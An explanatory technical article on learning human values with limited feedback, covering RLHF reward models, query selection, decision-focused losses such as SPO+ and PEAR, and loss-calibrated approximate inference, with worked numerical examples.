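# Learning Human Values Accurately Where Decisions Depend on Them

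## Learned rewards, policies and the choice of where to be accurate

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A system estimates what people value from their answers to questions, then learns behavior that scores well on that estimate. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard part of how companies train chatbots.

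Human answers cost money and time. Collecting them well for a language model takes hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Research budgets are far smaller. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, allowed some of their simulated robots only 20. So few answers can't cover everything a person might care about. Should a system that can ask for only 20 answers, or 1,000, learn people's values evenly, or only where the answers change what it does?

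Lindner and colleagues illustrate the choice with a robot that gathers food for someone on a small grid with walls. The robot has four moves and can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or some corn. More food is always better. Only two routes could be the best, and both pick up the cherry and skip the pear, so the choice between them depends on the apple and the corn. The robot can therefore choose the right route with two ratings, whereas learning about all the food evenly takes four.

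The saving depends on having the right shortlist of routes. If the person might hate cherries, the shortlist must include a route that avoids the cherry, and the cherry needs a rating after all.

### States, policies and returns

A state is the situation a system is in at a given moment, and an action is something it can do there. In an example of Lambert's, a thermostat's state is the temperature of the room and its actions are turning the heater on or off. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off." A policy can also be random, assigning a probability to each action in each state. A reward function, written r, gives each state (or each combination of state and action) a number for how good it is. The thermostat's reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

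Most formulations also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. A policy's return is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

There is a second way to write the return, and much of the argument about where to be accurate depends on it. Let f(s) be the average number of visits that a policy π makes to state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. Dividing these frequencies by their total gives the policy's visitation distribution. The return G is then each frequency times the reward of that state, added up over all states:

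G(π) = Σ f(s) × r(s)

A developer with a good simulator can estimate the visitation frequencies by running the policy many times, without asking anyone, but the rewards have to come from people. Lindner and colleagues assume in their problem setup that running the system takes few resources and getting answers takes a lot, though they point out that running the system also takes a lot in many applications.

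As a made-up example, suppose that each of the food robot's routes reaches the cherry after two steps and its second item after four, with γ = 0.9. The visitation frequencies are then 0.81 for the cherry and about 0.66 for the apple or the corn. If the person's true rewards are 5 for the cherry, 3 for the apple and 4 for the corn, the apple route has a return of about 6.0 and the corn route about 6.7. The cherry adds 4.05 to both. A robot that believed the cherry had a reward of 500 would overestimate each route's return by roughly 400, but would still pick the corn route.

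Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy chosen. Taking the apple route gives a regret of about 0.66. The robot with the absurd belief about cherries has zero regret, even though its prediction loss, the distance between its estimates and the truth, is enormous. Regret from acting on an estimate instead of the truth is called the estimate's decision loss.

For language models, the state is usually the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. Lambert explains that the standard setup has no chain of later states and no discounting, because the response does not determine which prompt comes next. Changing the policy therefore changes which responses appear but not the mix of prompts. This simplification does not apply to systems that act over many steps, such as robots or software agents.

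### Fitting a reward model and training a policy on it

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard procedure into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and train a policy to score well on the reward model. Developers then repeat the steps or run them side by side. Christiano and colleagues popularised this version of the method. Their raters watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said whether they preferred one, found them equally good, or could not tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

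Turning comparisons into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If a reward model currently scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person picks A. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to minimize the total penalty over all the recorded comparisons.

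Only the gap between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73%, so comparisons cannot show how good anything is in absolute terms. A gap of 2 raises the prediction to 88%. The fitted gap, which represents strength of preference, therefore depends on how consistently people choose one option. If they always choose A, the fit keeps improving however wide the gap becomes. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this problem by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. They reasoned that people make some slips even when the right answer is obvious.

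Once the reward model exists, it takes the place of the person. The policy tries out behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

average predicted reward − β × (divergence from the starting policy)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because a policy strongly optimized to raise its score will eventually find cases where the score is wrong.

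The procedure can work with little feedback. Using 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the performance of ordinary training on the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, though they ran each task only once with human raters. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Results were weaker on seven Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned something on most of them, but it never got past the first level of *Qbert*.

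*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a mismatch between how the reward model is fitted and how it is used may cause poor policies. The fitting step minimises errors in predicting the comparisons in the data, but the training step uses the model's scores to steer behaviour. Two reward models can predict the recorded comparisons equally well and still lead to different policies, and the fitting step does not select for the one that leads to the better policy.

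### The reward function as a stand-in for human values

All of this treats a person's values as a function that assigns one fixed number to each situation, which is a modelling convenience. In their formal account of RLHF, Casper and colleagues write only that the human "is assumed to have desires consistent with some reward function", and they warn that the framework departs from reality in several ways. Lambert lists some of these departures. Preferences drift over time, including during a long labelling session. How an interface displays the options affects which one people choose. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Different people disagree, and a single reward model may average over the disagreement without settling it. In his account, a reward model at best compresses something with many dimensions into one number.

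So "accurate" in this literature means only "close to r". In most of the experiments, the researchers also wrote r themselves. Lindner and colleagues, for instance, simulated all the answers using a programmed reward function that they hid from the learning system. This let them measure regret exactly, which would be impossible with a real person, but it also means that their results are about recovering a function that certainly exists, from a respondent who fits the model. I would expect choosing questions carefully to remain worthwhile with real people, since their answers are noisier and cost more, but it may not reduce the number of answers needed by as much.

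### Choosing questions, choosing a loss and approximating a belief

A developer who wants accuracy where it affects decisions can pursue it when choosing which questions to ask, when choosing the loss that the reward model minimises, and when simplifying a belief about rewards that is too complicated to compute exactly. Research on these three steps developed largely separately.

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, gives an example that separates the choice of questions from the choice of loss. A driver chooses between a road that always costs 1 and a road whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a single number x between 0 and 8. The driver should switch roads at about x = 1. Above x = 4 the right choice is obvious, so more measurements there improve the cost forecast without improving any decision. Liu advises sampling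 between x = 0 and x = 2, which is a choice of questions.

Now suppose the data have already been collected and cover the whole range. The straight line that fits them best overall puts the switch at x = 4, which is the wrong place, because the true pattern is not straight and the many points far from the switch strongly influence the fit. Another line fits the data worse overall but puts the switch in the right place. Preferring that line means choosing a different loss for the same data.

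Most work on choosing questions for reward models targets uncertainty in general, not the uncertainty that affects decisions. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, had a language model write sixteen responses to each prompt and asked for a comparison of the two whose ranking was most uncertain. For a prompt about the sentiment of a remark, their method chooses the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Some of that gain came from updating the policy continuously. A larger model made the comparisons in place of human raters.

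Choosing questions by uncertainty alone would still lead the food robot to ask about the pear. Lindner and colleagues compared ways of choosing 20 questions in a simulated corridor where a swimming robot had to reach a goal. Random questions resulted in a regret of 11.8. Questions with the highest information gain about the reward, meaning the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about it, did no better, with a regret of 13.3. Questions that helped to tell apart the policies that could still be the best resulted in a regret of 2.4, though the reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Christiano and colleagues had earlier chosen questions by uncertainty and found that this sometimes did worse than choosing at random. They wrote that the ideal criterion would be the expected value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision.

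A system's belief about rewards can be a probability distribution over possible reward functions, updated after each answer, instead of a single score per state. For a large neural network, the exact distribution is impractical to compute, so developers approximate it. In the neural-network version of their method, Lindner and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the single best-fitting set of parameters. Any such approximation loses information, and the loss can change the decision. Suppose the evidence leaves a 90% chance that an action is worth +1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. The average is −4.1, so the system should avoid the action. But a bell curve around the likelier value has an average near +1, so a system using it would take the action. Loss-calibrated inference methods choose the approximation based on the decision it will be used for.

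These choices have quite different results in the cases where the learner did not try to be accurate. If the food robot asks only about the apple and the corn and keeps a distribution over rewards, it stays as uncertain about the pear as it was at the start, which is correct because it has learned nothing about pears. If the walls later move and the pear comes within reach, that uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask.

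A reward model fitted purely for its decisions comes with no such warning. Liu shows that, for a large class of problems, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged, and that the loss is flat across wide regions of possible predictions. Scores of 3 for the apple and 4 for the corn work as well as 0.03 and 0.04. The cherry's score can be 5 or 500. The pear can have any value that does not change the route, and the value it ends up with depends on the starting point and the fitting algorithm, yet looks the same as a measured one. Reward learning has a further difficulty that Liu's routing problems mostly avoid. Computing the decision loss requires the true costs, and a person's comparison of two clips does not reveal the true rewards.

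Choosing questions well does not guarantee the better outcome, though. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which states to label with rewards on a fixed budget, and its learning algorithm assigns every unlabelled state either zero or the lowest possible reward. This is sensible for training one policy, but it gives invented rewards to the states nobody was asked about. Even Lindner and colleagues, who keep a full distribution while choosing questions, train the final policy only on its average. The distribution still contains the uncertainty about the pear, but this helps later only if whoever reuses the reward model keeps the distribution and checks it.

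## Judging an estimate by the decision it produces

Suppose option A is truly worth 10 and option B is worth 9. One model estimates them at 14 and 12. Its errors are 4 and 3, so its mean squared error is (16 + 9) / 2 = 12.5. It still ranks A first, so acting on its estimates gives zero regret. Another model estimates the options at 9.4 and 9.6. Both errors are 0.6, so its mean squared error is 0.36, about 35 times smaller. But this model ranks B first, and choosing B gives a regret of 1.

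Decision-focused learning trains models to reduce regret instead of prediction loss. It developed in operations research, where a delivery company might forecast travel times for a route planner to use. The usual practice, two-stage learning, trains the forecasting model to be as accurate as possible, then plans routes with its forecasts. Decision-focused learning runs the planner during training and adjusts the forecasting model according to how good the resulting routes are.

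Prediction error still matters. Perfect estimates lead to perfect decisions, and with two options the regret is at most the combined size of the two errors. Accurate estimates are therefore sufficient for a good decision, but not necessary. The choice of loss becomes important when some error is unavoidable, because it determines which estimates the error affects. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024), whose survey is also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrate this with the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag. Overestimating an item that belongs in the bag anyway adds to the prediction loss without changing what goes in, while a much smaller error about a borderline item can lead to a worse one being packed instead.

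### The decision loss

The standard definition comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. They wrote it for costs, which a planner minimises, but it works equally well for rewards. A decision is a list of numbers w, drawn from a known set of possible decisions. For a choice between A and B, the list is (1, 0) or (0, 1). For a route, it has a 1 for every road the route uses and a 0 for every other road. The value of a decision is r·w, which means multiplying each reward by the matching entry of w and adding up. If r̂ is the estimate of the rewards and w\*(r̂) is the decision that looks best under it, then

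decision loss = r·w\*(r) − r·w\*(r̂)

This is the regret from acting on the estimate. For the estimates 9.4 and 9.6, it is 10 − 9 = 1.

When a model's predictions make several decisions look equally good, the definition needs a rule for which one the system picks. A model that predicts zero for everything makes all decisions look equally good, so it would get a perfect score if we assumed the system picked the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the system picks the worst of the tied decisions.

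Policies fit this definition too. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visitation frequencies, so those frequencies can serve as w. The possible decisions are then the visitation frequencies that some policy can produce.

### Flat stretches and jumps

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each estimate moved slightly (the gradient) and then moves the estimates in the direction that lowers the loss. With the decision loss, there is usually no such direction. If the estimates move from 9.4 and 9.6 to 9.45 and 9.55, B still looks better, so the regret is still 1. It stays there until the estimates cross, then drops straight to 0.

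Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, point out that this is typical when the possible decisions form a finite list, or a shape with flat sides and corners. The best decision stays at one corner until the estimates have changed enough, and then it jumps to another. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, and averaging over many training examples only makes the steps smaller and more numerous. Searching directly for the lowest step can be computationally intractable, because Elmachtoub and Grigas showed that the problem includes minimising the number of mistakes in yes-or-no classification.

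### A convex substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced the decision loss with a convex one, meaning a bowl-shaped function on which going downhill leads to the lowest point. They called it SPO+, after the title of their paper. They derived it by raising the decision loss in three steps, so that a low SPO+ loss guarantees a low decision loss. Written for rewards, the steps are:

1. Add α r̂·w\*(r̂) to the decision loss and subtract it again, for some positive number α. This changes nothing, but the loss now contains the term (αr̂ − r)·w\*(r̂). Replace w\*(r̂) in that term with whichever decision makes the term largest. The total can only rise. For decision sets with flat sides, it doesn't rise at all if α is large enough.
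2. Set α to 2 for every training example.
3. The subtracted term is now 2r̂·w\*(r̂), twice the highest estimated value available. Replace it with 2r̂·w\*(r), twice the estimated value of the truly best decision. This is never larger, so subtracting it raises the total again. It also removes the only part that was not convex.

The result is

SPO+ loss = (highest value of (2r̂ − r)·w over all decisions w) − (2r̂ − r)·w\*(r)

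The scores 2r̂ − r are what the estimates would be if every error were twice as large. The SPO+ loss is how far the truly best decision falls short of the highest-scoring decision under those scores. It is zero only if the system would still choose correctly with its errors doubled.

For the estimates 9.4 and 9.6, doubling the errors gives 8.8 for A and 10.2 for B. A trails B by 1.4, a little more than the true regret of 1. For the estimates 14 and 12, doubling the errors gives 18 for A and 15 for B, so A is still ahead and the loss is zero.

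The SPO+ loss also has a usable gradient, which takes one extra run of the planner to compute. The gradient is twice the difference between the best decision under the doubled-error scores and the truly best decision. For estimates of 9.4 and 9.6, this gives −2 for A and +2 for B, so gradient descent raises A's estimate and lowers B's. A step of size 0.1 moves them to 9.6 and 9.4. The regret is now zero, but the SPO+ loss is still 0.6, because doubling the remaining errors would put B back in front. Another step moves the estimates to 9.8 and 9.2, the loss reaches zero, and training stops. The estimated gap is then 0.6 while the true gap is 1, but the SPO+ loss provides no gradient to correct the remaining error.

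Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, with unlimited data, minimising SPO+ is equivalent to minimising the decision loss itself if the costs are distributed continuously and symmetrically around their average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) bounds how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. But *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) notes that squared error has such guarantees too, so they are not a reason to prefer SPO+ to ordinary fitting.

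### Filtering the prediction error

Another approach still uses regret but changes the decision problem. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that keeps the system from choosing only A or only B, so it chooses a mixture and shifts it gradually as the estimates change. Stronger smoothing makes the gradient change less abruptly, but it also moves the smoothed decision further from the one the system will really make.

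Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, proved that for smoothed decisions the gradient of the regret has a simple form. It is the gradient of the squared error with the irrelevant directions filtered out. Their method, PEAR, computes it as follows:

1. Solve the smoothed decision problem using the current estimates.
2. Find the constraints that are limiting the decision, such as the rule that the shares of A and B must add up to 1.
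3. Compute the ordinary prediction error, r̂ − r.
4. Remove the part of the error that only pushes against those constraints, since it can't change the decision.
5. Scale what is left according to how strongly the smoothing resists movement in each direction.

When a mixture has two options, raising both estimates by the same amount does not change the decision, so step 4 removes the average of the two errors. The estimates 14 and 12 have errors of +4 and +3, and subtracting their average of 3.5 leaves +0.5 and −0.5. The estimates 9.4 and 9.6 have errors of −0.6 and +0.6, which average to zero, so step 4 leaves them unchanged. The first model, whose mean squared error was 12.5 before filtering, therefore has the smaller error after it.

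The formula holds only while the same constraints limit the decision. If the smoothed decision puts everything on A, the rule that B's share can't be negative also limits the decision, and in this small example the filter then removes everything. Lee and colleagues note that on linear problems the gradient can stay weak over large regions even with smoothing. To remedy this, they add back a controlled amount of the "irrelevant" error.

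Elmachtoub and Grigas also suggested blending the decision loss with squared error to get more sensible predictions. When they fitted straight lines to the costs of two roads by decision loss alone, the lines had zero training loss but looked nothing like the data, because any pair of lines that crossed in the right narrow interval did equally well.

### When ordinary fitting does as well or better

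If the model family contains the truth, the same model minimises both the squared error and the decision loss, so the better loss to train on is the one that needs less data to find that model. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that this is usually the squared error.

Their simplest test was a choice between two actions, where the right action depends on whether a measured quantity is above or below a threshold. The model had the correct form, and only the threshold was unknown. They ran 500 trials at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell in proportion to the sample size to the power −1.02 with squared error, and to the power −0.669 when they minimised the decision loss directly. Ten times as much data therefore cut regret about tenfold with squared error and slightly less than fivefold with the decision loss.

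The difference arises because squared error uses the size of every observed cost, while the decision loss uses only what the data imply about which action to choose. Minimising the decision loss therefore cannot distinguish between two thresholds that lie between the same neighbouring data points. Hu and colleagues proved that squared error's advantage extends beyond the toy example to linear decision problems in which near-ties between the best decisions are not too common.

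The results change when the model family is too simple. Lee and colleagues trained linear models on 1,000 examples to predict the costs of 40 roads on a five-by-five grid, then chose the route with the lowest predicted cost. The true costs were polynomials, and they raised the degree to make the linear models fit less and less well. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the cost of the best routes, averaged over five runs.

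| Degree of the true cost function | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

The choice of loss hardly matters at degree 2, but at degree 8 training for the decision removes more than two thirds of the regret. The linear model can't fit every road well, and the decision-focused methods put its errors where they change the route less.

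Some decision-focused methods still do poorly when the model is misspecified. Gupta and Huang studied a yes-or-no decision whose true cost followed a bent line, but the model could only fit a straight one. Without the bend, every method had a relative regret below 0.6%, even with 20 training examples. As they made the bend sharper, the regret of SPO+ rose nearly as fast as that of squared error. SPO+ is an upper bound on the decision loss, and the bound can be loose when no model in the family is close to the truth.

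Gupta and Huang's own substitute loss uses the fact that adding a small multiple of the true rewards to the estimates raises the highest estimated value at a rate equal to the true reward of the chosen option. Suppose A and B have true rewards of 10 and 9 but are estimated at 9.4 and 9.6. Adding a tenth of the true rewards gives 10.4 and 10.5, so the highest estimate rises from 9.6 to 10.5. Dividing that increase of 0.9 by a tenth gives 9, B's true reward. Measuring the rise over a larger step makes the loss change gradually where it would otherwise jump. Gupta and Huang proved that, under mild conditions and with enough data, minimising this loss finds the best decision rule in the family, even when the family does not contain the truth. However, the loss is not convex, so training can get stuck. In their experiments, they started training from the SPO+ solution.

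Choosing a better model may help more than choosing a better loss. On a similar grid of roads, Hu and colleagues compared squared error with SPO+ for three kinds of model. Squared error did better when the model had exactly the right form, but SPO+ did better when a linear model was used for a nonlinear relationship. Squared error also did better with a flexible model that could approximate many shapes, and its regret was only slightly higher than with the correct form.

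Reward models are usually large neural networks, so they are probably closer to the flexible case, which weakens the argument for training them on decision loss. But a reward model can be misspecified in ways that a bigger network wouldn't fix. The formula for how people choose between options may be wrong, or there may be no fixed reward function behind their answers. None of these experiments tested such errors.

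The decision problem may also change after training. Lee and colleagues trained models at degree 8, then changed the problem but not the costs. When they moved the start and destination on the road grid, the existing decision-focused methods became much worse, PEAR suffered less, and squared error held up best. The researchers suspect that the existing methods had memorised good routes instead of learning what the roads cost. Squared error was also the most robust when they lifted a ban on short-selling in an investment task, but it was less robust than PEAR when they reduced the capacity in a packing task. The filter helps explain why PEAR did worse than squared error in the first two tasks. It discards errors that don't matter under the current constraints, and new constraints can make some of them matter. Training for several possible decisions at once might help.

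### Decisions that unfold over many steps

A policy makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situations that come later. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, published a method for this case. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) Their method treats the visitation frequencies as the decision. Let f(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the system is in state s and takes action a. Finding the best policy then means making

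Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

as large as possible, subject to two rules. No frequency may be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states and from the state itself. Dividing f(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability with which the policy takes action a there.

This formulation is entirely linear, so computing the gradient takes much less computation. It requires solving a system of equations with one row per state, whereas an older decision-focused method required one row for every combination of state and action. In a stock-ordering task with 36 states and 31 actions, that reduces the system from 1,116 rows to 36. Zhao and colleagues can shrink it further by grouping similar states.

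In their tasks, the model also predicts how actions lead from one state to another. Visitation frequencies that are possible under the predicted dynamics may be impossible under the true dynamics, and can therefore score higher than any real policy. The researchers add a penalty for violating the true dynamics. They also average the solutions to several randomly simplified versions of the problem to make the changes between policies less abrupt.

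On a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, two-stage learning had a regret of about 45, the older decision-focused method about 10, and the best version of the new method about 3. That version also trained 7.5 times as fast as the older method. In the stock-ordering task the gain was modest, because two-stage learning already did well.

However, this gradient comes from the predicted dynamics. Zhao and colleagues explain that if the estimates affect only the rewards, the frequencies stay the same until the best policy switches, so the gradient is zero again. This applies to a developer who has a good simulator and is unsure only about what people value.

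SPO+ would work there, because known dynamics fix the set of possible visitation frequencies. Its gradient is twice the difference between the visitation frequencies of the policy that would be best if the errors in the estimated rewards were doubled and those of the truly best policy. Suppose the food-gathering robot from the previous section wrongly prefers the apple route to the corn route. Both routes visit the cherry with a frequency of 0.81 and neither visits the pear, so the gradient is zero for both foods. It is about +1.3 for the apple and −1.3 for the corn, so training lowers the estimate for the apple and raises the one for the corn. If the robot initially estimated the cherry's reward at 500, training would leave that estimate unchanged.

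*Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) includes an experiment that comes closer to learning values, because the rewards were unknown. On a five-by-five grid, about a fifth of the squares were cliffs with an average reward of −10. The model had to predict each square's reward from its features and then plan a path to a safe corner. The researchers trained it on seven grids, with 100 recorded journeys through each, and tested it on two new ones. When the recorded journeys were random, two-stage learning scored −12.0 and the best of four decision-focused versions scored −9.6. When the journeys were close to optimal, the scores were 4.2 and 5.7.

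All four versions beat two-stage learning on average, but a different one did best each time. Some leads were small compared with the margins of error, which were around 1. The training objective included the ordinary prediction loss with a weight of 0.1, so it too blended the two losses.

### Learning without seeing the true rewards

Every method so far uses r during training. A developer can't double or filter an error without knowing what it is. This is often not a problem in operations research, where a delivery company, for example, can look up how long past journeys took. Elmachtoub and Grigas train on pairs of features and observed costs. Zhao and colleagues assume that the true rewards and dynamics are available for every training example, and in Capitaine and colleagues' setting the system sees the true cost after each decision. Wang and colleagues' recorded journeys included the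 reward at every step. With human values, nobody observes the 10 and the 9, so developers have only people's judgments about the options.

Noise alone would be manageable, because the value of a decision is linear in the rewards, so ratings that are correct on average also give the correct value on average. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of noise by multiplying each road's cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. At degree 8, the regret was 20.7% with squared error and 10.4% with PEAR, so PEAR's advantage shrank but remained. Gupta and Huang found that the regret of SPO+ grew as the noise became less symmetric, and there is no particular reason to expect human errors to be symmetric.

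Comparisons are a bigger problem because they don't record how much better one option is. A single answer of "A" doesn't show whether B is worse by 0.1, 1 or 5. Many answers together can determine the difference, but only if the assumed link between rewards and choices is right.

A comparison also covers only two behaviours, but the decision loss depends on the best of all possible decisions, including ones nobody has shown to a person. When costs are fully observed, developers can leave the best decision's value out of the training objective, because the model's predictions don't affect it. Liu warns that this shortcut can fail when costs are only partly observed. Hu and colleagues listed learning from partial feedback, where the data include only the total cost of the decision taken, among the settings that still needed attention.

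A developer can keep a probability distribution over the possible rewards and average the regret over it. If the developer instead fit one reward model to the comparisons and treated its scores as the truth, the decision loss would measure only agreement with that model. For example, if the model scored A at 9.4 and B at 9.6, choosing B would count as zero regret, even if A were better.

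## Approximating a belief with the decision in view

Averaging regret over a belief requires computing the belief, which nobody can do exactly for most large models. Loss-calibrated inference is a family of methods for approximating a belief so that decisions based on the approximation stay good, even if it describes the rest of the belief less accurately. The methods come from Bayesian statistics, where the belief someone should hold after seeing the evidence is called the posterior.

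### An exact belief serves every decision

Let θ be whatever is uncertain, p(θ) the exact posterior, and L(θ, a) the loss from taking action a when θ is the truth. The expected loss of an action is

R(a) = Σ p(θ) × L(θ, a)

and the best action is the one with the lowest R. The posterior depends only on the prior belief and the evidence. The loss comes in afterwards, so the same posterior works for every loss function.

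Changing the posterior p to suit a particular decision can't improve that decision. The action chosen under p already has the lowest expected loss under p. If a developer replaces p with another distribution and takes the action that looks best under that one, the expected loss under p will be the same or higher. Expected loss is measured under p here, so the argument depends on the prior and the model of the evidence being sound.

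The utility function can become relevant to inference when the developer can only approximate the posterior, since any approximation will contain some error. Morais and Pillow (2022) point out in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* that changing the utility function does not change the posterior, but may change the best approximation to it.

### Where ordinary approximations lose accuracy

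The usual approach is to choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and find the member q closest to p. Variational inference measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over possibilities weighted by their probability under q. This penalizes q severely for putting probability where p has almost none, but only slightly for missing a small, separate cluster of possibilities. Expectation propagation, another standard method, roughly matches the mean and spread of p instead.

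*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates the problem with a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. In a version with made-up numbers, the posterior puts 95% of its probability in a bell curve around 300° and 5% in another around 400°, both with a standard deviation of 10°. Running the plant above 380° causes a meltdown, with a loss of 1,000, while shutting down has a loss of 10. The operator should therefore shut down if the chance of a meltdown is above 1%. Under this posterior the chance is 4.9%, so running the plant has an expected loss of about 49.

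| Approximation | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 380° | Decision | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 300° | 10° | almost zero | run | 39 |
| Matching mean and spread | 305° | 24° | 0.09% | run | 39 |
| A curve chosen for the decision | 320° | 30° | 2.3% | shut down | 0 |

The third curve describes the temperature poorly, because its peak is at a temperature the plant almost certainly doesn't have. But it keeps enough probability above 380° to produce the right decision.

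Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge an approximation by the expected loss of the resulting decision minus that of the best decision, both computed with the exact posterior. They show that one form of KL divergence is a special case of this measure, in which the "decision" is to report the entire distribution. Ordinary inference is therefore calibrated too, but for that reporting task.

KL divergence and regret can rank approximations in opposite orders. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, considered a posterior over four quantities, with a correlation of 0.70 between the first two and 0.35 between the other two. An approximation that kept only the stronger correlation had a KL divergence of 0.074, compared with 0.624 for one that kept only the weaker. But for a decision that depended on the weaker correlation, the first approximation had a regret of 0.12 and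 the second had none.

### A workable objective

Nobody can minimise the extra expected loss directly, because computing it requires the exact posterior. It also leaves too much open. With two possible actions, infinitely many bell curves lead to the right one and tie for first place. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues derived a substitute:

1. Turn losses into utilities by subtracting them from a constant M that is larger than any loss, so U(θ, a) = M − L(θ, a). The best action now has the highest expected utility.
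2. Take the logarithm of the expected utility, and multiply and divide by q inside it. This changes nothing, but turns the expected utility into an average under q of p(θ) × U(θ, a) / q(θ).
3. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Swapping them therefore gives a lower bound:

log(expected utility of a) ≥ −KL(q, p) + (average under q of log U(θ, a))

The first term is higher when q fits p well in the ordinary sense, and the second is higher when the action does well under q. Developers can compute the first term up to a constant without knowing p exactly, as they do in standard variational inference. The algorithm holds the action fixed and adjusts q to raise the bound, then holds q fixed and picks the action with the highest average log utility. It repeats these two steps until the action stops changing.

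Adjusting q this way amounts to fitting it to a reweighted posterior, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by the utility of the current action there. This can make the algorithm less cautious. In the plant example with M = 1,001, running the plant has a utility of 1,001 if the temperature is safe and 1 if it isn't. If the current action is to run, reweighting shrinks the chance of a meltdown from 4.9% to about 0.005%. If the current action is to shut down, the utility is 991 at every temperature, so reweighting changes nothing and the best-fitting curve is still the one around 300°. The algorithm ends up running the plant whichever action it starts with.

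Morais and Pillow found the same failure in their own version of the reactor problem. Variational inference, expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all led to the decision to leave the reactor on. Only their new method, loss-calibrated expectation propagation, led to shutting it down. Expectation propagation builds q as a product of simple factors, one for the prior and one for each observation. It replaces one factor at a time with the exact term and refits q's mean and spread. Morais and Pillow add a factor for the utility of the action that currently looks best. The resulting curve exaggerates the smaller peak, as this decision requires.

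### Small gains in experiments

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested the variational algorithm on 100 synthetic yes-or-no classification problems with 15 training points each. A score of 0 meant that the decisions matched those the exact posterior would produce, and a score of 1 meant that every decision was the opposite. When the penalty for missing a "yes" was about five times that for a false alarm, calibration improved the score of a simple bell-curve approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation without calibration scored 0.0011. When the penalty for missing a "yes" was 20 times as large, calibration made almost no difference (0.1891 against 0.1890), while expectation propagation scored 0.0033.

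Morais and Pillow repeated the design with 20 data sets per setting. Neither calibrated method differed significantly from its ordinary counterpart. The variational methods scored between 0.05 and 0.15, and both versions of expectation propagation scored below 0.002. On these problems, using a better general approximation helped far more than calibrating a worse one.

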